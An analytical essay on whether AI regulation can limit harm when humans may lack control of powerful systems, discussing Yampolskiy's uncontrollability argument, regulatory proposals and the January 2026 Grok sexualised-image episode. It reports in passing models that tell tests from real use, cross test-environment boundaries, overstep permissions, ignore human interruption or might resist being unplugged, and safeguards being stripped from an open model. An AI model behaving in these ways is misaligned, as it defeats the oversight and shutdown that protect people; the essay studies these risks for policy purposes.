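# Can regulation of AI reduce harm without control over powerful systems?

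## What regulation does, what control does, and how the two differ

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces on the people and organisations that build, sell or use AI. Control means the ability of humans to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. A law applies to a company or a user, but whether the system then does what the company wants is a technical matter that legislation cannot settle. The two are easy to confuse because many AI laws assume that somebody controls the system.

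Doubts about the technical side of control have grown. In July 2026, the United Nations (2026) released the first findings of its scientific panel on AI and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) states that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would stay controllable. How much harm can rules on people still prevent if control is missing or in doubt?

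### A speed limit and a car's brakes

A speed limit is regulation. The police enforce it against drivers, but it has no physical effect on their cars. Brakes are control, because they slow a car whether or not a law exists. Speed limits work on ordinary roads because nearly every driver can slow down. Even a law-abiding driver will break the limit if their brakes fail on a hill, and fining them afterwards does not slow the car.

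Many traffic laws would still help if cars had bad brakes. A town can close the street outside a school, and compulsory insurance pays the injured. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, mentioned in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), combined rules that depended on the driver's control of the vehicle with rules that didn't. It limited steam engines on the roads to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, which worked only if the driver could keep the engine to that speed. It also required someone to walk ahead with a red flag, which gave people time to get out of the way even if the engine could not stop.

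Control can be confused with regulation because it can also look like a set of rules. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots obey three laws, beginning with a ban on injuring humans. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, points out that these were not laws in the sense of commands that a state enforces. Asimov's fictional engineers built them into the robots' brains, where they limited what a robot could do. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons instructions attempts something similar. A statute requiring this training is regulation, and its effect depends on whether the training works.

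"Regulation" also has wider senses. Chesterman, following a standard textbook, distinguishes binding commands from state influence in general, such as subsidies, and from all social or economic pressure, including market forces. Only binding commands count as regulation in the narrow sense. Voluntary pledges by companies may well reduce harm, but a company that drops its pledge doesn't violate a binding command.

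*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes control in its glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. One person can lose that ability while another keeps it, so Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), distinguishes a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. When a car is stolen, for example, the owner loses control of it to the thief, and the law can still pursue the thief. After a general loss of control, there is nobody in the thief's position for the law to pursue.

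Loss of control here means that humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Scherer lists malfunctions, security breaches, the speed of computers and flawed programming as possible causes. Scherer adds that even a general loss of control need not do much harm as long as the system's objectives match those of the public. The problem is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions or limits set by those responsible for it. Whether a system attempts something harmful is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can stop it, and the two questions need separate estimates.

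### Models, agents and the measurement of training

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers by running the model on huge amounts of data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An AI agent carries out tasks with many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Bengio and colleagues note that people have less chance to intervene before a failure does damage, because agents act on their own.

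An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Researchers and smaller companies gain a lot from such models. But according to the same report, a developer cannot recall the weights after publication, users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and people can run the model where nobody monitors it.

Lawmakers who want to single out powerful models usually do so by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy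 about 53,000 such chips for a week. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals would also limit the speed of the hardware used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions a figure of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a computing cluster. A cluster that fast could in principle complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 28 hours.

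*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes the popularity of compute thresholds, which single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, mainly to their being an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning trade secrets. It is still a crude proxy for danger. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation that a given ability requires, and changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that it should generally not determine by itself which safeguards a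 model needs. That seems right, because the amount of computation used in training cannot show whether a model's safeguards work.

### Five points at which a rule can act

A public authority can intervene when someone decides whether to build a system, during training and testing, at release, during use, and after harm occurs. For each of these points, the table gives an example of a rule that works without control of the AI and one that does not.

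| Point | Works without control of the AI | Works only if someone has control |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Refuse permission for training runs above a set size | None, since no system exists yet |
| Training and testing | Test for dangerous abilities and report the results | Remove dangerous behaviour; contain the model during tests |
| Release | Forbid sale or publication | Allow release on condition that safeguards hold |
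| Use | Keep AI out of certain settings | Keep a person able to interrupt the system |
| Aftermath | Compensate victims, warn others, repair damage | Switch off or correct the system |

A rule on building AI does require power over people and hardware, and critics have long focused on that requirement. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey of the debate up to 2015, cites John McGinnis's argument that research on human-level AI can be done in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons require substantial infrastructure. It also cites Kaushal and Nolan's warning that any project willing to evade the rules would gain a speed advantage over the rest. Scherer still thought regulation feasible, because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in the research. So far Scherer has been closer to right about frontier models, because they need tens of thousands of chips,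 far more than anyone keeps in a garage. This may not last if algorithms keep improving, and a ban in one country may not bind another. Chesterman gives the example of stem-cell research, where limits imposed by the United States in 2001 left American researchers behind their foreign counterparts.

Rules on training and testing mostly produce information. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into well-defended computer networks. If the developer can train the behaviour out, the rule has reduced the danger through control. If the developer cannot, the useful response is to hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. Testing can also be risky in itself, and the World Internet Conference points to documented cases in which frontier models crossed the boundaries of a test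 environment and affected real systems. A duty to test a powerful model therefore depends on somebody being able to contain it.

If a regulator refuses to allow a model's release, the developer has to do little beyond keeping the weights secure, but conditional permission requires more. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later or cut off a user, provided that the safeguards work. The developer of an open-weight model loses those options once the weights are published, so release is the last point at which a rule on the developer can have much effect. A rule on release also does not cover what a company does with a model it keeps in-house.

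The two kinds of rule are most alike when they govern how AI is used. If the law forbids a hospital to connect an AI agent to its drug pumps, the agent cannot misdirect the pumps, however badly it behaves. If the law allows the connection as long as a nurse can interrupt the agent, patients are safe only if interruption works. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends attention to where a system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because knowledge of the systems' abilities and inclinations is still poor. But keeping a system physically disconnected is more dependable than restricting its permissions,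 because restrictions work only if the system cannot or will not exceed them. The World Internet Conference cites simulations in which some models overstepped their permissions or did not comply when a human interrupted them.

Liability law can compensate victims after harm occurs and give developers a reason to take more care, but it does not stop a system that is still running. Scherer doubts that victims can rely on compensation, because a learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its designers. If courts find that behaviour unforeseeable, victims may have nobody to claim from. Chesterman, however, expects existing liability rules, with compulsory insurance, to cover most private uses of AI, such as transport and medical devices. Duties to report incidents let other companies fix the same flaw before it harms someone else. But of the 24 countries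 whose preparedness the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing incidents and near misses.

### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula shows which part of the harm each kind of rule can reach:

Expected yearly harm = N × p × (1 − s) × D

The harm that AI systems do in a year depends on how many systems people run, how likely each one is to act harmfully, how likely somebody is to stop it in time, and how much damage it does if nobody stops it. Control mainly affects the second and third factors, because people who can direct a system can keep it from acting harmfully, and people who can halt it can limit the harm when it does. The law can require safer behaviour or more reliable shutdown, but somebody has to be able to provide them. Regulation can act more directly on the number of systems and the damage they do. Licences and bans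 reduce the number of systems, while rules that keep AI out of power stations or make banks keep a manual fallback reduce the damage.

In an invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, companies run 20 powerful systems, each with a 5% chance per year of acting harmfully. Staff stop nine harmful acts in ten, and each act they miss causes €100 million in damage. Expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × €100 million, or €10 million a year. If the staff lose all ability to stop the systems, expected harm rises to €100 million a year. The government cannot restore that ability, so it licenses only ten of the systems and bars them from the settings where they could do most damage, which halves the damage from each act. Expected harm then falls to 10 × 0.05 × €50 million, or €25 million a year.

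Harm has fallen by three quarters, although nobody has regained control of any machine. The country is still worse off than when the off-switch worked. To bring harm back down to €10 million, it would have to cut the number of systems to four, with D still at half. It would also lose any benefits the banned systems might have provided, which the formula leaves out.

The example is probably too kind to the rules. It keeps p at 5% after control has gone, although whatever disabled the off-switch might also make misbehaviour likelier. If p rose to 20%, expected harm would be back at €100 million even with N and D halved. Nor does N stand still. In a projection from 2025, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2027 was wide, from Epoch AI's conservative figure of about 10 to an aggressive one of about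 80. On the central projection the number doubles in little more than a year, so a one-off halving would not last long. (These are counts of models. One model can run as many copies at once, and N is larger still if each copy counts.)

### When one failure is enough

The analysis so far assumes that a country can repair the harm from a failure and may suffer it again. If a single failure were irreversible, the chance of at least one failure would matter, rather than the average yearly harm. If the systems fail independently, that chance is 1 − (1 − p(1 − s))ᴺ. With 20 systems, p at 5% and nobody able to stop them (s = 0), it is 64% in a year. Halving N lowers it only to 40%. Halving D may be meaningless if the damage is the loss of everything people wanted to protect.

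The 40% risk also covers only one year. Ten systems over two years carry the same 64% risk as twenty over one, so the rule mainly gives people more time. That is useful if somebody uses the time to restore control. To cut the yearly chance to 1% with 20 systems that nobody can stop, p would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, and it is hard to see how a rule could achieve that without a great deal of control. Without control, the law can still keep N at zero for such systems.

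Independence is a strong assumption because copies of one model share its flaws. In the extreme case, they might all fail together or not at all. The chance of a failure would then stay at 5% whether ten copies run or twenty, so halving N would be even less useful against an irreversible harm.

Real harms are harder to classify than this. Stix and colleagues rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and distinguished three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. They say the boundaries are approximate. The averaging formula works well for deviations and tolerably for bounded cases, but it is nearly useless for strict ones.

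Most of the AI harm recorded so far comes from the same kinds of incident happening repeatedly, such as fraud with faked voices and faces. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that logged about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the rise may reflect greater press attention. A law passed after such harms have begun can still do good, because thousands of cases are still to come.

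Laws on technology usually come late. Chesterman cites a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, too little is known about a technology's harms to justify slowing it, and by the time the harms are clear, changing course is expensive and slow. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible or reversible, but that doesn't help after an irreversible harm has happened, so a rule against such a harm has to be made before there is proof of it. Chesterman accepts the case for precaution against AI that might turn against its makers, but in 2023 he judged that stopping well short of general AI would be excessive because general AI still seemed far off. In 2026, the World Internet Conference called for developers to be cautious with work that could lead to superintelligence until they have established adequate safety and controllability.

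So regulation can make up for much of a loss of control where the harm is bounded and keeps recurring, by reducing how many systems run and how much each can damage. Where one failure would be final, it can do far less once the systems are running. Four questions carry this over to any particular law, incident or treaty proposal:

1. What harm was at stake, and could anyone have reversed it?
2. Whom did the rule bind?
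3. Did the rule rely on someone controlling the system?
4. What changed as a result?

Regulation's reliance on control is easy to overlook because statutes rarely state it explicitly. A duty to "ensure human oversight" is a rule on a company, but it protects nobody if the overseer cannot stop the AI system.

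## Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody will ever have full control of a sufficiently advanced AI. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), and then in a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). If he is right, rules that depend on control will fail against such a system however carefully legislators draft them.

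Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He answers for the hardest case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, which is an AI that repeatedly uses its growing ability to redesign itself until it is far more intelligent than any person. Computer scientists often study the worst case because a method that handles it will also handle easier ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that only plays noughts and crosses, because they can check all of its source code. He leaves the cases in between, which include today's frontier models, to future work.

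### Explanation, prediction and verification

Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt put the premises more simply in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). To control a superintelligence, people would need to explain its choices, predict what it will choose next, and verify that their explanations and predictions are correct. They argue that people cannot fully do any of these.

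A neural network's output depends on billions of numbers. Nobody could follow an accurate explanation that included all of them, so any explanation people can follow leaves something out. Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with far more of them.

Yampolskiy gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

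Verification means showing that a system will behave as intended. Engineers can prove some things about a program, but the proof may contain a mistake. Even a program that meets its specification can do harm that nobody thought to rule out. A system that keeps rewriting itself would need a new proof for every version. People would therefore have only probabilistic confidence in it, which Yampolskiy and Hunt consider unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

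These limits are most severe for a self-improving superintelligence, because the gap between the system and the people checking it keeps growing. Yampolskiy argues that using another AI as the checker doesn't help, because it would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it checks, and somebody would then have to control the checker.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy also questions whether anyone could want full control. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!", and he distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car responds.

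| Kind of control | What the car does | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger's, taken literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road | The passenger's, with some common sense from the car |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | The car's, about what the passenger wants |
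| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | The car's, about what is good for the passenger |

Further down the table, a foolish order does less damage and the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy claims that no kind of control gives people both complete safety and complete control. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" and it fails to follow the order whether it obeys or not. He argues that under delegated control, an AI serving what people would want if they were wiser would be serving those imagined people instead of the living ones. The two middle kinds trade some safety for some control.

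The "Disobey!" paradox proves little, because a lift can't carry out a self-contradictory order either, and people still consider lifts controllable. Whether "stop" works matters far more for safety, and a machine that can't make sense of "Disobey!" may still stop every time it is told to. A law could require explicit control for the stop command and let the car use common sense to interpret other commands.

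The trade-off is more serious, because a car that anyone can control can also be controlled by a murderer. Yampolskiy counts this as part of the control problem, because people are themselves unsafe and so leaving them in charge cannot be safe. But societies already deal with dangerous people in charge of obedient machines by regulating the people. This works imperfectly for cars and would work imperfectly for AI, but it means that safety does not have to depend entirely on the machine.

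### Theorems and analogies

Some of the argument rests on real theorems. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. Yampolskiy also quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, who applied similar reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists, which can tell for any program whether running it would harm humans.
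2. Write a program that first runs some other computation and harms humans only if that computation finishes.
3. The checker's verdict on this program would reveal whether the computation ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell this for every computation, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single test that works on all programs. Engineers may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe, or build a cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Yampolskiy notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he quotes, says that controlling a machine from outer space would be hopeless, but that this is fortunately not the task. Engineers can design a system with control in mind.

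Yampolskiy argues that safety-minded researchers probably won't build the first general AI. A top machine-learning conference drew over 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw 100, so he puts these researchers at about 1% of the field. Even if each were ten times as productive as their colleagues, they would have only a 9% chance of building general AI first. In the other 91% of cases, he says, humanity would face an arbitrary AI.

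This reply is weak. Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to which laboratory will build advanced AI first, or to how much safety work that laboratory does. Even a carelessly built AI is one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from studying it. But the reply does identify a real gap in Russell's answer. Developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, and they have little reason to choose a design that others can check unless somebody gives them one, as a law could.

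The proof about prediction also has a gap, because people who cannot predict a system's individual actions may still be able to predict the outcome or the limits on those actions. A beginner at chess cannot predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win and that every move will be legal. Likewise, people might not know what a superintelligence will do next but still know that it cannot reach a certain network, provided that the barrier blocking its access holds. Yampolskiy grants that predictions better than chance remain possible.

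Yampolskiy also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics. It says, roughly, that a controller needs as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it has to counter. The law is a theorem, but its use against human control of AI is closer to an analogy, because the range a controller needs depends on the goal. A jailer can keep a door locked without matching a prisoner's every thought. The same objection applies to Yampolskiy's broadest claim, that the less intelligent cannot permanently control the more intelligent. He considers one apparent exception, that babies get far more capable adults to look after them, and answers that babies are safer with their parents but don't control them. That seems right, and it shows that people can be fairly safe without control if the stronger party cares about them.

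Yampolskiy quotes other critics who object that showing control is difficult does not show it is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution. Yampolskiy answers that the burden of proof lies with those who think control is possible. But the lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that no safe design exists, which is what his article concludes. His answer is much more persuasive as a rule about who should have to justify a dangerous project.

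Even optimists about AI alignment see a substantial risk of failure. Tobias Baumann argued in 2018 that designers have great freedom and need only one approach to succeed. He put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of others. The lower figure implies a 20% chance of failure, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept that chance of a fatal design flaw in an aircraft.

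### Why Yampolskiy rejects partial control

Yampolskiy answers all such estimates by saying that, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He holds that every security system eventually fails. If the yearly chance of an escape stays constant, the cumulative risk does approach certainty over time, as it would for any irreversible failure.

But how soon it does so depends on q. At 1% a year, the chance of an escape within a century is 63%. At one in a million a year, it is 0.01%. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors routinely accept small risks, and these two rates call for very different laws. A proof that q is above zero doesn't show which rate applies.

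Yampolskiy has a good reply, which is that nobody knows q for a superintelligence. Engineers learn how often aircraft fail from past failures, but people may get only one chance with the worst case. q would also be unlikely to stay constant for a system that keeps improving itself.

In his article, Yampolskiy is less pessimistic about weaker systems. He allows for an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control and the remaining risk is limited. He also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. His worst-case argument is therefore no reason to abandon oversight of the models that companies sell today. Evidence about those models, such as the simulations cited by the World Internet Conference in which some of them overstepped their permissions, matters more to a regulator than any theorem. Anyone who sees AI as a normal technology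 will also doubt that the worst case will happen at all.

### Rules for a system that nobody can control

If Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence, a duty to install an off-switch would be nearly useless. He and Hunt expect such a system to exist in many copies in the cloud and to foresee every attempt to unplug it. Liability would come too late, and a regulator would learn little from a safety test about the system's next version.

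In 2023 the two called for a pause in development and wanted companies to prove their products safe before release. If, as claimed, no such proof is possible, their rule would permanently forbid superintelligence. A legislature that adopted it would do better to say so openly or to state how much risk it will tolerate. Otherwise companies would spend years applying for a permit that nobody can obtain.

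The journal article is more tentative. Yampolskiy would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. He also suggests research on collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, which are easier to control individually and might together do much of what a general AI would do. He wants people to be able to undo whatever decision they make.

However, a ban has to bind a great many people. Yampolskiy quotes Dustin Juliano's argument that somebody could copy an AI proven to be safe, remove its safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated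 $5 million to train.

If partial control is not good enough for Yampolskiy because every safeguard eventually fails, then his own remedy, a ban, is not good enough either, because people eventually break bans. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century, the same as a control system with that annual failure rate. Anyone who supports a ban on these grounds has to accept that reducing a risk is worth something even when nobody can eliminate it, which means partial control is worth something too.

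### Harm from obedient AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre agrees with Yampolskiy about superintelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", the two are so different in speed and range of action that the fern would control nothing. Aguirre says that this "approaches a mathematical fact", though a footnote admits that the formal results are less well vetted than those of pure mathematics. (The two men's views are not wholly independent evidence. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which partly funded Yampolskiy's work.)

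Aguirre's more original point concerns AI that does what its owners want. A safety standard can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but he doubts that it would stop companies from replacing their workers wholesale, people from letting AI run their companies, or governments from using AI for surveillance and weapons. In these cases somebody profits and the model is working as intended, so better control would not help. It might make things worse, since an obedient system is more reliable for surveillance.

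A legislature can still act on these harms without regulating how a model behaves. For example, it can restrict surveillance or require companies to have human directors. Aguirre's objection is mainly about time. He thinks humanity could perhaps adapt, but not as fast as AI is improving.

He would therefore have the law prevent the most dangerous systems from existing. In his view the danger lies in the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and a system without all three can remain a useful tool. He proposes that governments:

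- require developers to account for the computation they use to train and run AI;
- set hard caps on both;
- impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on developers of systems that combine all three properties, with personal criminal liability in some cases;
- demand guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most capable systems.

Security features in the chips would help to enforce the caps. A chip could perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence. This form of control acts on the hardware and doesn't need the model's cooperation. It would work as long as the model could not tamper with the chips or persuade somebody to renew the licence. A superintelligence of the kind Aguirre fears could probably do both, so the cap on training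 has to take effect before one exists.

The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run about a hundredth of the size would give the same result. Aguirre concedes that a cap would not stay useful for very long if the most capable models followed the same trend.

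### Acting on the people who build

The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin are less alarmed. They do not think a large-scale AI calamity is likely, and they think an existential one is even less likely, but they consider the chance high enough to justify regulation. They describe the legal system as a very old attempt at alignment. Tax, environmental and criminal law are all meant to align the interests of people and firms with those of the community, though they never fully succeed. A superintelligence might ignore every statute, but the threat of financial loss and of prison for its directors can still influence a company deciding whether to train one.

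Arbel and colleagues use "systemic regulation" to mean regulating AI as a technology, from research and training onwards, in addition to regulating particular uses. In 2023, an IBM representative had urged Congress to regulate only the uses, such as credit decisions and screening job applicants. Arbel and colleagues reply that a general-purpose system has too many uses for a regulator to handle one at a time, and that people can run a released model almost without trace. They favour requiring firms to obtain a licence before developing a new system, with oversight of its design, objectives, training runs and tests.

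An accident at OpenAI shows what such oversight might catch. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, so the model learned to produce the text that people rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They still had control of the run, since anyone awake could have stopped it. A licence could require somebody to monitor training, so a rule can reduce harm by making people use the control they already have.

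Arbel and colleagues also want victims to be able to sue, but they don't want to rely on lawsuits alone, because harm from AI can be hard to trace and the penalties may be too small to deter. The threat of damages also stops growing for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

For those harms the three recommend a maximin approach, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They see attempts to build recursively self-improving AI, the system in Yampolskiy's worst case, as well suited to precautionary regulation or prohibition. They consider a serious chance that control will fail enough to justify such measures, and do not claim that control is impossible.

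The usual objection to such caution is that precautions can also do harm, as Chesterman notes, for example by delaying a useful medicine. Arbel and colleagues answer that regulation need not mean a complete ban, and that later generations could still decide to speed up. This answer works well for a narrow prohibition on self-improvement, but less well for a broad licensing system, under which delays would harm patients who need a medicine now.

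If the path to general AI becomes clearer, Chesterman would require kill switches and efforts to align such a system's values with human ones. If Yampolskiy is right about such systems, the kill switch would fail when people needed it most. But Chesterman also makes two arguments that don't depend on a kill switch: that human control requires limits on the kinds of AI anyone may develop, and that people and companies must remain accountable for what they do through machines.

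Scholars differ on how much one country can achieve alone. Chesterman considers a national ban ineffective without a treaty and a body to administer it, and some campaigners want a treaty that would forbid superintelligence everywhere. Arbel and colleagues think the United States could do a good deal by itself, because advanced research is concentrated there and in China, and to a lesser extent in Europe. Some legislators are not waiting for a treaty; Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would impose national bans.

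A rule on the decision to build also works only if regulators can identify that decision. A nuclear reactor requires a site and a construction permit, but a company may build a self-improving AI without ever formally deciding to. Arbel and colleagues observed that developers had already made preliminary versions, such as AI systems that write detailed code. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI was increasingly contributing to its own improvement. A ban would have to distinguish a model that helps engineers write code from one that designs its successor, and a company can move from the first to the second in steps too small for any one to look like a violation.

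## Sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026

A regulator can see a product that people already use far more easily than a private decision to build one. The chatbot Grok is such a product. Its maker, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also owns the social network X, where anyone can address Grok's account in a public thread. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children, asking Grok to undress them, and the account posted the results publicly.

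*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a single reply on X did what had previously taken an abuser four steps: finding a suitable tool, uploading a photograph of the victim, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that simple requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the safeguards.

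Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

### Counting the images

To estimate how many of these images were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which implies a total of 1.8 million.

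The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, the total would be about 3 million sexualised images. This total is higher than the other estimate partly because it includes men and children, and the Center's definition covers anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method tested for consent, so both totals may include pictures that adults wanted of themselves.

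The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Accounting for sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Even the lower overall estimate is very large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

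### What the authorities did

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). On 8 January the European Commission extended an earlier order, requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), but the separate Grok app still made pictures for anyone (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026).

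Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, when Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, California's attorney general began an investigation, and X announced that it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that, in countries where such images are illegal, X would also block users from generating them with the version of Grok built into the network.

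Formal decisions have been much slower. The Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called the investigation a stress test for that law on 3 December, when there was still no outcome. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced an audit of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding on those duties as of 14 October. A fine could reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

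Ofcom did get one concrete change. Its staff noticed that users of some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault at once. But the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

### Did the harm fall?

On X it almost certainly did. Several groups measured how much of Grok's output was sexual, but they used different definitions:

| Dates | Who counted | What they measured | Share |
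|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images, broadly defined | 65% |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person without consent | About 3% |

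Only the two figures from AI Forensics are directly comparable. They show that the share of images that were sexualised fell more than fivefold in about two weeks. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users also significantly reduced the total number of images, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen by more than the share did. No total has been published for the later period, so we can't calculate how much more.

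A rough calculation suggests that the paywall could not have caused this by itself. Before the change, verified accounts made 22% of the images. If they had continued at the same rate, output would have dropped from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000, which is still three times the level before Musk's post. A paywall doesn't change what the remaining users ask for, so the fall in the share suggests that X had also begun to filter requests, perhaps a day or two before it said so.

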